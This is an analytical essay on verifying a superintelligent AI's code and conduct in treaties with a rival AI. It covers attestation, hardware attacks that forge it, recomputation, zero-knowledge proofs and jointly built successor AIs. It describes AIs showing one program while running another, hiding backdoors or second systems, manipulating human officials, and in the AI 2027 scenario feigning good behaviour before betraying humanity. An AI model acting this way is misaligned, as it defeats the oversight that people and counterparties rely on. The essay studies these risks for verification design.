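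A controller can limit what the network receives as well as what it does. If the network can receive only one of 1,000 standard messages before a decision, and starts from the same state each time, the rival can test all 1,000, and a backdoor triggered by any other message can never activate.

The controller's proof is about numbers in a computer, so it applies to the real border only if those numbers are right. If the controller gets a ship's position from a neural network that interprets images, a flaw in that network could let a ship cross even though the proof is correct. The ship could send its own position instead, but then the rival would have to trust the equipment that sends it. The rival also has to confirm that no ship can move without the controller's order.

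The network can also exert influence without going through the controller. It might persuade a human official to order a raid, or hide instructions in an ordinary message. The designers could have the controller restrict messages too, but detecting manipulative sentences takes the kind of judgment that required a network in the first place.

Promises to do something difficult are also harder to guarantee than promises not to do something. The controller can release fuel at noon without the network's help. But if the treaty requires the representative to deflect an asteroid heading for the rival, the network has to design the mission. The controller can reject a dangerous plan, but it can't produce a good one if the network doesn't.

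Even humans might be able to check a short controller and its proof, and so confirm that the rules hold. Judging whether the rules are good enough requires superintelligence, because a superintelligent network could combine many permitted orders into a plan that harms the rival without breaking any rule. Before signing, the rival would have to search for such plans itself, at least as well as the network could over the whole term of the agreement.

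## Showing that the disclosed program is the one that runs

Proofs, simulations and inspections apply to the program the rival received. Suppose the designers prove that the disclosed controller never sends a ship across the border, but the ships take their orders from a different program. The rival can still lose its territory even though the proof is correct.

George Hotz, a programmer, raised this problem in a debate with Yudkowsky in August 2023. The two disagreed about whether superintelligences could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. According to *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a summary on LessWrong, Hotz argued that sharing source code would fail because it creates security risks and because superintelligences have an incentive to lie to each other.

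Hotz's post from the next day, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), gives other reasons and doesn't mention faked code. Hotz is 99 percent sure that this kind of cooperation is impossible for two complex systems with limited time, can't see how practical AIs would prove such things about each other, and says that source code is the last thing he would give to someone he was negotiating with.

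One commenter on the summary describes how someone could fake this by altering a program but keeping an original copy in a sealed container. The copy answers all the other side's questions while the altered program acts. The commenter thinks special hardware could prevent this, much as a phone keeps its secret keys in a separate processor that the main system can't read. But humans or some other third party would have to supply that hardware, and superintelligences that have escaped human control would be running on whatever machines they had.

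If the representative can show one program and run another, it can change its action without the rival seeing any difference. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this rules out cooperation in the border game, however good the disclosed program is.

### Remote attestation

Cloud computing customers have a milder version of the rival's problem, because their programs run on machines that someone else owns. Many server processors therefore offer a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that an enclave can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted.

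If the representative ran on such a processor, the rival could check it remotely:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program as it loads. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find two files that share one.
2. The rival sends the chip a random number that it has just chosen.
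3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is new, the representative can't replay an old answer.
4. The rival checks the signature against a certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip. There may be several certificates in a chain, each vouching for the next, with the manufacturer's own key at the top.
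5. The rival computes the fingerprint of the disclosed program on its own computer and compares the two.

If everything matches, the rival has evidence that a genuine chip loaded exactly the disclosed program. The fingerprint has to cover everything that could affect the outcome, including the weights and the software that starts the machine. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a system that uses a security chip found in most servers to fingerprint the machine's basic software, startup program and critical system files. The paper points out that without such evidence, a company could have an auditor approve one model and then give its users another.

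Their demonstration also links a model's weights to the code and data used to train it. A rival could use such a record to check that the model's maker had followed an agreed procedure, rather than cheating during training to hide a backdoor. But the demonstration covers only fine-tuning (extra training of an existing model) and doesn't detect poisoned training data. Nobody outside the project had audited it.

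### Who made the chip

Each step of attestation replaces trust in the representative with trust in something else.

| Step | What the rival has to trust |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The chip measures everything that runs, and nobody can find a second program with the same fingerprint |
| Random number | The representative can't predict the rival's choice |
| Signature | Nobody has copied the key out of the chip or can forge a signature without it |
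| Certificates | The manufacturer vouches only for genuine chips and has kept its own key secret |

The rival can supply the random number itself, but most of the rest depends on the manufacturer. If humanity's side built the chip, it could have kept a copy of the key or made the chip report whatever fingerprint it liked. If the rival built the chip, the representative would run inside a machine its opponent had designed, which might copy its weights or interfere with its decisions. The two sides could buy from a third party, but then both would have to trust that party and everyone able to put pressure on it.

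Rival countries already face this difficulty, and Cankaya starts from it in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya doubts that countries would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments or from the vendors' own governments.

Taking the chip apart doesn't prove that it is free of sabotage. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture without adding parts or changing its layout, in a way that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A superintelligence could inspect chips far better than people can, but its opponent could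 also hide sabotage better.

### Attacks by the machine's owner

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation. Two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected servers with an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, says the necessary devices cost $50 to $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap took less than 45 minutes and gave the researchers a key for forging attestations from Intel's SGX enclaves. Intel's verification software accepted the forgeries. With one of them, the researchers joined a blockchain's test network and received a secret meant only for genuine enclaves.

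A month after WireTap, some of the same researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that works on newer servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack affects Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and applications that rely on NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, and so nearly every server product of this kind then on sale. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000, but the researchers carried theirs out for less than $1,000 with secondhand equipment.

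The Intel machine the attackers used was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. Once they had its key, they could sign any attestation. They also passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation from a different computer while their own ran its work unprotected. This is the deception Hotz's objection describes, carried out on commercial hardware.

The manufacturers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists several generations of its Xeon processors as affected but says such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't repair the processors already in use.

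That position makes sense if the customer trusts the cloud company to guard its building. It doesn't help a rival, because the representative's machines belong to the side the rival is checking. That side has physical access from the start and a superintelligence to plan the attack.

Attackers don't always need physical access either. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes a 2026 attack on AMD's EPYC server processors that lets a dishonest cloud host forge attestation reports. The researchers reported that it succeeded every time.

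Chuang and colleagues say that some users of enclaves now check a processor's location, or accept only listed processors in secure buildings. This shifts trust from the chip to whoever guards the building. A representative and a rival could use a site that both guard, but then most of the assurance would come from the guards.

Imperfect attestation can still support cooperation in the border game. The representative knows whether it can forge an attestation. If it would swap programs whenever it could, the rival needs to be more than one-third confident that it can't forge one. After the findings of 2025 and 2026, a rival would have little reason to be even that confident in a commercial processor under the representative's control.

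#### Weaknesses in the cryptography

A forger that could produce valid signatures without the key wouldn't need access to the chip. A large enough quantum computer could do this for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, two of the most common kinds.

Post-quantum signatures are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. But their security depends on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, and a superintelligence might find a fast way to solve them.

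A rival can't assume that a cryptographic method is safe from superintelligences just because people have relied on it for years. Hotz's 2023 post assumed that a superintelligence won't be able to crack AES, a widely used form of encryption. The rival could ask that the representative's chip sign each answer with several unrelated methods, so that a forger would have to break all of them, though this would not help if someone had copied the keys.

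### Recomputing a sample

Cankaya's proposal avoids trusting the chip that runs the AI. It is meant for an agreement between countries such as the United States and China, where an inspector wants to know what an AI data center is doing and the owner wants to keep its weights and its customers' data secret. The method has four steps:

1. The owner's AI computers sit inside a closed perimeter, and all their communication with the outside passes through monitored cables.
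2. Simple devices on these cables fingerprint everything that goes in or out. The inspector receives only the fingerprints, while the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to produce data that match them.
4. Three computers inside the owner's building rerun the AI's work on these data and compare the results with the record. The owner trusts one of the computers, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. They release a verdict only if they all agree.

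The fingerprints commit the owner to a record before the owner knows which parts the inspector will check. If the owner ran a different program, the recorded outputs will generally differ from the declared program's, and recomputation will expose the difference. A different program that produced the same outputs would go undetected, but its behavior in every recorded case would match the declared program's.

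Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Both need to inspect only much simpler parts, such as a splitter that copies a light signal using two fused glass fibers. The splitters also let the owner see everything the inspector's devices send out, so those devices can't leak the owner's secrets unnoticed.

A recomputation is useful only if an honest owner passes it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change a network's output. Cankaya therefore has the owner record the details that determine this order, such as the hardware type, software versions and how many requests the computer handled together. Cankaya demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a language model with four billion weights.

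Mismatches can still have innocent causes, such as a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. The agreement soon collapses if the inspector treats every fault as a betrayal, but excusing every fault lets the owner pass off betrayals as faults. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how they will investigate mismatches, but does not specify a procedure.

#### How many violations escape

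Suppose the rival recomputes a fraction *s* of the representative's decisions, and each decision has the same independent chance of being in the sample. If the representative uses a different program for *n* decisions, all of them escape with probability

(1 − *s*)*ⁿ*.

The table shows the result when *s* is 1 percent.

| Violations (*n*) | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
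| 41 | 66% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

If there are no false alarms, deterring betrayal in the border game requires at least a one-in-three chance of catching it. Recomputing 1 percent of decisions is therefore enough if a betrayal requires at least 41 violations and the rival finds out in time to withhold its own cooperation.

Cankaya does the calculation in reverse, starting with the number of checks. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all computations broke the rules. With 3,000 checks, the limit falls to 0.1 percent. These figures don't depend on the total number of computations, so a huge data center needs no more checks than a small one.

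This kind of sampling works well for rules that a cheater would have to break many times, such as a ban on training large models, but badly for a treaty that a single order can destroy. To have a one-in-three chance of catching one false decision, the rival would have to recompute a third of all decisions, and it might still learn the result only after the raid.

#### Checking an order before it takes effect

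The two sides could recompute each of the few most important decisions before anyone acts on it. Cankaya describes a precedent called TrustGuard, in which a small device checks an untrusted processor's work and holds back the processor's output until the check succeeds. The prototype's logic took only 3,543 lines of code in a hardware design language, which is short enough that formally proving it correct looks feasible.

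The small controller described earlier would fit this arrangement. Each side could build its own chip to run the controller's program, and a ship's engines would start only if both chips issued the same order. The representative's side would have to corrupt or bypass the rival's chip to send a ship across the border. The two sides would still need to guard the ship against rewiring, but they wouldn't have to agree on a manufacturer.

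Requiring both sides' chips to agree works best for promises not to do something, because any disagreement stops the ship. If the promise is to release fuel at noon, either side can block the release by making its own chip fail. A rival's chip could also stop the representative's ships when they had every right to move, so the representative would want to limit the rival's veto to ships near the border.

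### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. The representative would commit to its weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. For each decision, it would prove that the network with those weights turns the input it received into the output it gave. The rival can check the proof on its own computer, so it doesn't have to trust the machine that made the decision or know where that machine is.

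The difficulty is that producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. Cankaya gives figures for two existing systems and extrapolates to a model 100 times larger, assuming that the computation required keeps growing with the square root of model size.

| Model size (weights) | System | Cost of one proof |
|---|---|---|
| 81 million | ZKML | About an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory |
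| 13 billion | zkLLM | 803 seconds on one A100, an AI chip from NVIDIA |
| 1.3 trillion | Extrapolated from zkLLM | About 8,030 seconds on one A100 |

The zkLLM figure is for one pass through a text of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). By a rough calculation, an A100 needs about a third of a second for the pass itself, so producing the proof takes a few thousand times as long.

Sampling makes this practical for large data centers. Cankaya considers one with 200,000 AI chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 chips only produce proofs for a 13-billion-weight model, they can cover about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. A day without a failed proof gives 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. That could still be up to almost five million requests, and a representative might be able to start a war with just one.

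A treaty is easier in this respect because the representative could prove every important decision. At the extrapolated speed, proving one decision based on 2,048 tokens would take a single A100 a little over two hours. If the representative first reasoned for a million tokens, and proving time rose in proportion to length, the proof would take one chip about 45 days or 1,000 chips about an hour. According to a survey Cankaya cites, specialized hardware is expected to make proving 10 to 100 times faster.

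There are several limits to what such a proof would tell the rival:

- Current systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. The proof is therefore about a slightly different network. The differences are small on average, but they could tip a close decision, so the representative should act on the output that it proved.
- The proof covers the input that the representative declares. If someone feeds the network a false report that the rival has already attacked, the rival could receive a valid proof of a decision to retaliate.
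- Nothing in the proof forces anyone to act on the output. The controller could close this gap by refusing every order that arrives without a valid proof.
- The proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions, as signatures do. Some types are designed to resist quantum computers, but their proofs are larger.

### Timing checks

One commenter on the Hotz debate suggests checking remote hardware by timing its answers, since a machine that has to answer quickly has no time to fetch the answer from somewhere else or to imitate another machine. Suppose Alice sends Carol a program that takes 10 seconds to produce a secret on a particular chip. If the fastest known imitation of that chip would take 20 seconds and Carol's answer arrives after 10.5, then Carol either ran the program on the real chip or has faster hardware than Alice knows about. Alice can then use the secret to set up a secure connection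 to that chip.

Cankaya discusses a version that checks a machine's memory. The inspector asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data the machine is supposed to hold. Memory in the same server responds in about 0.1 microseconds, but fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds, so a late answer suggests that the data were stored elsewhere.

The same technique can show that a machine has no room for a hidden program. The inspector fills all the machine's memory with random data and then asks for samples. If the machine returns them correctly and on time, the data must be taking up the memory. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their disks takes hours. The machine can't do its normal work in the meantime, so this is a way to clean it before loading the disclosed program.

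The inspector needs a trusted clock very close to the machine. Light travels 300 meters in a microsecond, so a cheater could cancel a one-microsecond delay by putting its second computer 150 meters closer to the clock. SAGE, a system for checking graphics chips, relies on an Intel SGX enclave in the same computer to act as the clock, but the 2025 attacks have undermined such enclaves. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

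Timing checks also assume that the inspector knows the fastest hardware the other side could have. This assumption is reasonable when a few companies make all the advanced chips. It is much weaker against a superintelligence that designs its own, because a secret chip twice as fast as any known chip would pass Alice's test while imitating the ordinary chip.

### Hidden second systems

Even perfect attestation covers only one machine. Humanity's side could run the disclosed representative as promised while using another AI to raid the rival. The representative might not know about the other AI, just as a sincere negotiator program may not know what its sender intends.

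The rival gets −1 from a raid whichever AI ordered it, so it has to know about everything that acts for humanity's side. If it is certain that the representative is genuine but only 30 percent confident that there is no second system, its confidence is still below the one-third it needs, and it defects.

None of the methods above closes this gap. Cankaya's system monitors only the data centers where inspectors have installed its devices, so it can't detect hidden ones. To find those, an inspector would have to track chips from the factory onward, or look for the power they use and the heat they give off. That is plausible on Earth today, where few factories can make advanced AI chips. It would be much harder with a civilization spread over many star systems, where any asteroid might contain a computer.

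How many sites the rival has to inspect depends on how many hidden sites a raid requires. Suppose humanity's side has 900 sites. If a single hidden site can carry out a raid, the rival must inspect 300, chosen at random, for a one-in-three chance of finding it. If a raid takes ten hidden sites working together, inspecting 36 gives the same chance of finding at least one of them.

The rival could therefore concentrate on checking the means of attack. A second AI with no ships can't cross the border, and ships, fuel and shipyards are harder to hide than a computer. If the two sides verify that the agreed controller runs every ship that can cross, the number of other AIs matters less. They would have to keep checking, because a hidden AI could build new ships. Joint construction would more thoroughly leave a second system with nothing to use, because both sides would hand their resources to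 a new AI that they build together.

### What will run next year

An attestation shows what a chip had loaded when it answered the challenge. The rival can examine the disclosed program for any way of replacing itself, but the program's code can't stop the owner from switching off the machine after the attestation and starting another program.

In Cankaya's system, the inspector keeps the fingerprints and can ask about old ones at any time, as long as the owner still has the data. A cheater therefore has to avoid detection by future inspection tools as well as today's. This deters a side that expects to survive long enough to face the consequences, but it doesn't return territory the rival has already lost.

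The rival can repeat the challenge to detect later swaps. If it does so every hour, a replacement program can run for at most an hour before an answer is missing or wrong, provided that nothing else can answer in its place. This is enough if a raid takes much longer than an hour to prepare and the rival can respond in time.

Distance makes the evidence older. Suppose the two sides are four light-years apart and the rival sends a steady stream of challenges. Each answer is four years old when it arrives. If humanity's side replaces the representative and launches its ships on the same day, the rival notices the missing answers four years later. Ships traveling at half the speed of light take eight years, so the rival has four years to prepare. At 90 percent of the speed of light, they take about 4.4 years, leaving the rival a little over five months.

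## Replacing mutual inspection with a jointly built AI

If the representative and a rival keep inspecting each other's machines, each is always checking hardware that its opponent owns and can change. Joint construction replaces this with one inspection. The two sides build a new AI together, each watching the whole process, and then hand it their resources.

### From one rebuilt AI to a shared one

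The idea grew out of a proposal that Tim Freeman made on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Suppose the representative wants to prove that it runs a particular program. It lets the rival watch it build a new machine to run that program, then transfers all its resources to the new machine and shuts down. The rival doesn't need to know what the old machine was running, because the old machine no longer controls anything.

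Wei Dai saw that this procedure would produce a single AI for both sides if the rival also shut down and gave its resources to the same new machine. In 2008, Dai argued that checking a new AI as it is built seems much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. The two AIs would also need to check their successor only once. Dai thought that any society of AIs might therefore merge into one.

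AIs that can't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal, with a trusted third party checking the changes. Dai noticed that this process might stop when only two groups were left, since there would be nobody left to be the third party. Two groups that build an AI together don't need a third party, because they check the work themselves.

A machine under construction is easier to check than an existing one because the two sides can examine each part before it goes in and choose a design that is easy to understand. They can also build on neutral ground, where neither controls the surroundings. When the rival inspects the representative's existing machines, the representative controls almost everything the rival sees.

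### The protocol

The procedure has four steps:

1. The two sides exchange proposals until they agree on a program.
2. They build a machine to run it, and both watch the construction.
3. Each side transfers its resources, such as ships, factories and fuel.
4. The original AIs shut down, and the new one acts for both sides.

Dai later described this as a game. Each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each different program it receives. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to its machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. In equilibrium, both players send the same program and transfer everything. The program cooperates if both have done so and defects otherwise.

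In the border game, each player then gets 2. If a rival sends a different program or keeps its resources, it faces a machine that defects using everything the representative transferred, so the rival gets at most 0.

One commenter objected that somebody has to give up control first. Dai proposed programming the new machine so that, if only one side transfers its resources, the machine acts exactly as that side would have acted. A side then loses nothing by transferring first. But the machine needs a copy of each side's decision procedure to do this, and the other side may be able to study that copy before it transfers anything. A simpler fallback would restart the first side's AI and return its resources.

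The two sides could also transfer their resources gradually, so that neither risks much at once. A commenter pointed out that some assets, such as privileges and obligations involving third parties, can't be divided.

AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 about a race to build superintelligence, describes two countries gradually replacing their old AIs with one that they designed together. If one side backs out when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, along with all of its opponent's infrastructure.

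If each side starts with 100 equally useful machines, a side that backs out after replacing 30 has 70 machines against 130. If the rival instead starts with 200 and the representative with 100, a rival that backs out after both have replaced 10 percent still has 180 against 120. The rival loses its advantage only when both have replaced 25 percent, which leaves 150 on each side. The representative could therefore ask the rival to replace a quarter of its machines before the representative replaces any.

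### The merge game and the source-swapping game

Dai conjectured in 2009 that AIs can make exactly the same agreements by merging as by reading each other's source code. Commenters worked out the mathematics by comparing two games.

In the merge game, each player submits a fallback action for itself and a joint plan that specifies an action for every player. If the joint plans match, the players carry them out. Otherwise, each player takes its fallback action. In the border game, both could submit the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect". A player who submits any other plan gets at most 0, so these submissions are an equilibrium.

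The source-swapping game is the program game from earlier sections. Any agreement that the merge game supports also works there, because both players can submit a copy-matching program that contains the joint plan and the fallbacks.

The argument in the other direction uses the security value, the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

1. In an equilibrium of the source-swapping game, each player gets at least its security value. Otherwise, it would switch to a program that guarantees that much.
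2. The players can submit the outcome of this equilibrium as their joint plan in the merge game.
3. As a fallback, each chooses the action that holds the other to its security value, even if this is costly for itself.
4. A player who submits a different plan then gets no more than its security value, so it gains nothing by deviating.

Both games therefore support the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, including the very unfair ones, so building a joint AI does not get the representative a better deal.

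#### Fallbacks that use chance

The argument needs fallbacks that can include random choices. Suppose the rival hides a ship behind one of two moons, and the representative searches one of them. Whichever player knows the other's choice can always win, so without random choices, what a player can guarantee depends on who has to choose first.

This matters because a player who deviates in the merge game already knows the other's fallback. If both players can toss a coin, the representative can find the ship half the time and the rival can escape half the time, whoever chooses first. For two players with opposed interests, the minimax theorem guarantees that randomizing always removes the advantage of choosing second, so a random fallback can hold a player to its security value.

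#### The correction about coordinated chance

Players in the source-swapping game can coordinate their random choices, but the first version of the merge game did not allow this in a joint plan.

Suppose the two sides want the same indivisible star and agree that the representative should get it with probability 0.6. Each side puts a secret random number from 0 to 9 in its program. The programs add the numbers and keep only the last digit, and the representative gets the star if that digit is below 6. Neither side can bias the result as long as the other chooses its number at random and keeps it secret. The same is true of the random strings that simulating programs can combine.

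The commenters corrected the merge game by allowing the joint plan to include a shared random choice. The two games then support exactly the same outcomes, namely all those that give each player at least its security value on average, including outcomes that depend on shared chance. Dai added that a separate step for transferring resources doesn't change this result, because the joint machine can use the fallbacks if a player fails to transfer.

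Dai also noticed that keeping the numbers secret requires the two sides to swap programs at the same time. A joint machine could avoid this requirement by drawing the number itself after it is built, if both sides have checked how it does so.

### Choosing the joint AI's goals

The equivalence is about enforcing agreements. Dai wanted to remove the need for courts and left bargaining as a separate problem, but the two sides must agree on what the new program should do before they can write it.

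In 2008, Dai proposed that the new AI maximize a weighted average of the two sides' utility functions, which measure how much each side values each outcome. But if both sides value every star equally and the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, the new AI gives every star to the side with the larger weight. One commenter suggested that the two sides bargain over a probability for each set of weights and then draw the weights at random, though this could leave humanity with an even chance of getting nothing.

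The result also depends on how quickly each side's gains diminish. Suppose humans value a share *x* of the stars at √*x*, while a rival values its share at exactly the size of that share. With equal weights, the new AI maximizes √*x* + (1 − *x*), which gives humans a quarter of the stars, because beyond that point extra stars are worth more to the rival.

Even if the weights are fair, one side may have good reason to refuse to merge. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes an AI that succeeds only if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that needs 60 percent to become staples. They can't both succeed, but both could fail if they fight or split the universe evenly. A new AI with equal weights would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. If that was paperclips, the staple AI would refuse, since it should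 agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50 percent chance of success.

The two AIs could accept a coin toss between the goals. But an AI that follows standard decision theory never strictly prefers a coin toss to both possible results, so the new AI would choose the more likely goal. The two sides would therefore have to make the coin toss a binding part of the agreement.

Differences in belief cause a similar problem. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe, and trying a combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 2.7 units. An AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying it, and leave the safe alone. The original AIs would foresee this and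 refuse to merge.

The representative and the rival could avoid both problems by building a joint AI that only enforces a fixed division of the stars. The AI wouldn't have to combine the two sides' values or beliefs, and each side could use its share as it liked. But this would give up some of the gains that a more ambitious merger might produce.

### Whether the problem of trust has only moved

Critics of joint construction argue that trusting the new machine is the original problem in another form. Both sides must still confirm that its code does what they agreed and that its hardware runs that code. Critics also ask what the new AI could do that the original AIs could not. The usual answer is that the originals could act the same way, but neither trusts the other to do so.

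The first point is partly right. If the joint AI is a neural network, both sides still have to show that it follows the agreed policy. Either side could try to hide a backdoor in it, although they could prevent some kinds by jointly generating the random numbers used in training. A slightly more able rival might also suggest a design with a flaw that the representative can't find. The two sides could reduce these risks by jointly building only a controller small enough that they could prove how it would always behave.

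Joint construction helps most with sabotage that one side would otherwise carry out alone, such as copying a chip's secret key. It helps less with mistakes, which joint observers can miss as easily as separate ones.

#### Building several copies

Some checks destroy the hardware they test, as when inspectors cut a chip into thin layers. The two sides can therefore build several copies of the machine, choose one at random to use, and take the rest apart. If Freeman's procedure rebuilds only the representative, the rival can choose which copies to inspect. In a joint project, both sides need to influence the choice, because otherwise one side could select a copy it had sabotaged.

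Suppose the two sides build 20 copies, keep one at random and inspect the rest, and that inspection always finds sabotage. A saboteur who alters one copy succeeds only if that copy is kept, a 5 percent chance. Altering two or more never works, because at least one of them is inspected.

If each inspection independently has only a 20 percent chance of finding the sabotage, the saboteur does best by altering four or five copies, which succeeds about 10 percent of the time. Altering all 20 succeeds only about 1.4 percent of the time, because all 19 inspections would have to miss the sabotage. But if the inspectors don't know how to recognize that kind of sabotage, they will miss it in all 19 copies, and building more copies won't help.

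The machine put into use also comes from the same group as the ones the inspectors took apart, whereas a copy that an AI hands over for inspection might not match the running AI.

### Reserves and distance

Joint construction doesn't reveal what either side has left out, so a side could take part in the whole procedure while keeping a second AI and some resources hidden.

One reply is that a small hidden reserve would be too weak to matter. If each side starts with 100 machines and the rival hides 10, the joint AI still controls 190. In AI 2027, the treaty would also require the joint AI to search for hidden data centers. Once that AI runs most of a country's infrastructure, the country's own machines help to expose the country's violations. But these replies assume that power depends on the amount of hardware. If ten hidden machines are enough to launch a devastating weapon, the joint AI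 has to find them before they launch it.

Distance also makes joint construction harder. Two sides four light-years apart could meet in the middle, but each would have to send a delegate able to inspect the work. Each would then have to trust that the other side hadn't corrupted this delegate on the way.

The new AI also has to take control of resources in both places. If it stays at the construction site, its orders take two years to arrive, so the two sides would probably build a copy for each territory. The copies would start with the same program but receive different information, so they might reach different decisions. A rule such as "never send a ship across the border" would still work, because each copy can follow it without hearing from the other. A plan that depends on sharing resources as needs change is much harder to run from two places.

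Each side would also need observers in the other's territory to watch the transfer, because signals from four light-years away would be four years old when they arrived.

### The treaty AI in AI 2027

In one ending of AI 2027, the United States and China both rely on misaligned superintelligences, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. After an arms buildup, the two AIs propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. People believe the new AI will want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch as the United States replaces every chip that runs Agent-5.

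The deal is really a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, neither of which is acting for people. They design Consensus-1, which inherits their goals and eventually kills nearly everyone. The monitors can confirm that the old AI is being replaced, but people can't tell what goals its replacement has.

According to the scenario, designing such an AI is impossible today but will be easy once people can align superintelligences, because an AI that can be made to follow its developer's specification can also be made to follow a treaty. The replacement itself would still be tricky, since each side would have to confirm that the other was really carrying it out.

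In AI 2027's other ending, the US superintelligence is aligned with a committee of company leaders and officials. China's AI is misaligned and weaker, and the United States gives it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 follow-up written with the AI 2027 team, comes closer to the representative's situation. Elara-3, an AI aligned with the United States, negotiates with two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The misaligned AIs get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a smaller but certain share to a gamble.

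The three AIs then design a new Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so factories spend nearly a year making chips that can't run anything else. Until there are enough of these chips, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They also search for hidden computers and bioweapons. The two sides therefore still need to inspect each other while they build the joint AI.

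In the story, the design works, although even the AIs that produced it aren't entirely sure beforehand that it will. The follow-up's author says the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into war, and chose the peaceful version partly because it was easier to model. The follow-up also took the idea of Consensus-1 from the original scenario, so the two stories are not independent evidence that a treaty AI would work.

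### What humanity would hand over

In a full merger, humanity's representative transfers everything it controls to the new AI and shuts down. If the new program's statement of human values contains a mistake, humanity may have no AI or resources left to fix it.

Humans could keep the power to correct the joint AI, but the rival would object if that power also let them cancel the agreement. The rival could ask for the same power, but then neither side would be protected. If every change needs both sides' consent, the rival can demand concessions before agreeing to fix a mistake that harms only humans.

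The two sides could divide the program into parts with different rules for changing them. Changes to the border would need both sides' consent, while humans alone could change how the joint AI uses their share. For example, if the AI interpreted "keep people healthy" as a reason to force medical treatment on people, they could correct this without affecting the rival. The rival would want proof that no such correction could alter the border, so the designers would have to write the program in a way that made this proof possible.

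A narrower arrangement would leave the representative in place and give the joint AI control of only the ships that could cross the border. People could then correct the representative on everything else. In the follow-up scenario, Consensus-1 similarly enforces the agreement while Elara-3 keeps serving the people it represents. But this narrower agreement would cover less, and the rival would have to keep watching for new ships that the joint AI didn't control.

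People might also start by giving the joint AI a small territory and extending its control if it behaves well. This would help them find accidental mistakes in the program. But good behavior is weak evidence that the AI has no hidden goals, because an AI that had them would have a reason to behave well until it controlled enough to stop pretending. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 waits so long before betraying humanity that most people think alignment has been solved.

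Humans also depend on the representative to check the joint program. If they discover that the representative is misaligned while they can still correct it, they may be able to recover. After a full merger, its goals would be part of an AI that people couldn't change without the rival's consent. People would therefore need stronger evidence of the representative's alignment before letting it merge than before letting it sign a treaty they could later leave.

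## What being transparent costs

The methods described so far all let a rival see more of the representative or its replacement. In the border game, FairBot loses nothing by being seen, because defecting is its best reply to betrayal anyway. But in bargaining, refusing a bad offer can hurt the side that refuses, so a rival that can read how the representative will respond can choose the demand that takes the most from it.

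### Exploiting a readable policy

Suppose the representative and a rival want the same asteroid belt. Each can yield, accepting a share, or insist on taking most of it. The representative's payoff is listed first.

| | Rival yields | Rival insists |
|---|---|---|
| Representative yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Representative insists | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken. Insisting is the better reply to a rival that yields (a payoff of 4 instead of 3), and yielding is the better reply to a rival that insists (1 instead of 0).

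A rival can exploit a representative that always gives its best reply. The representative reads the rival's program, works out what the program will do, and picks the action with the higher payoff. A rival that knows this can submit a program that always insists. The representative reads that program correctly and yields, getting 1 while the rival gets 4.

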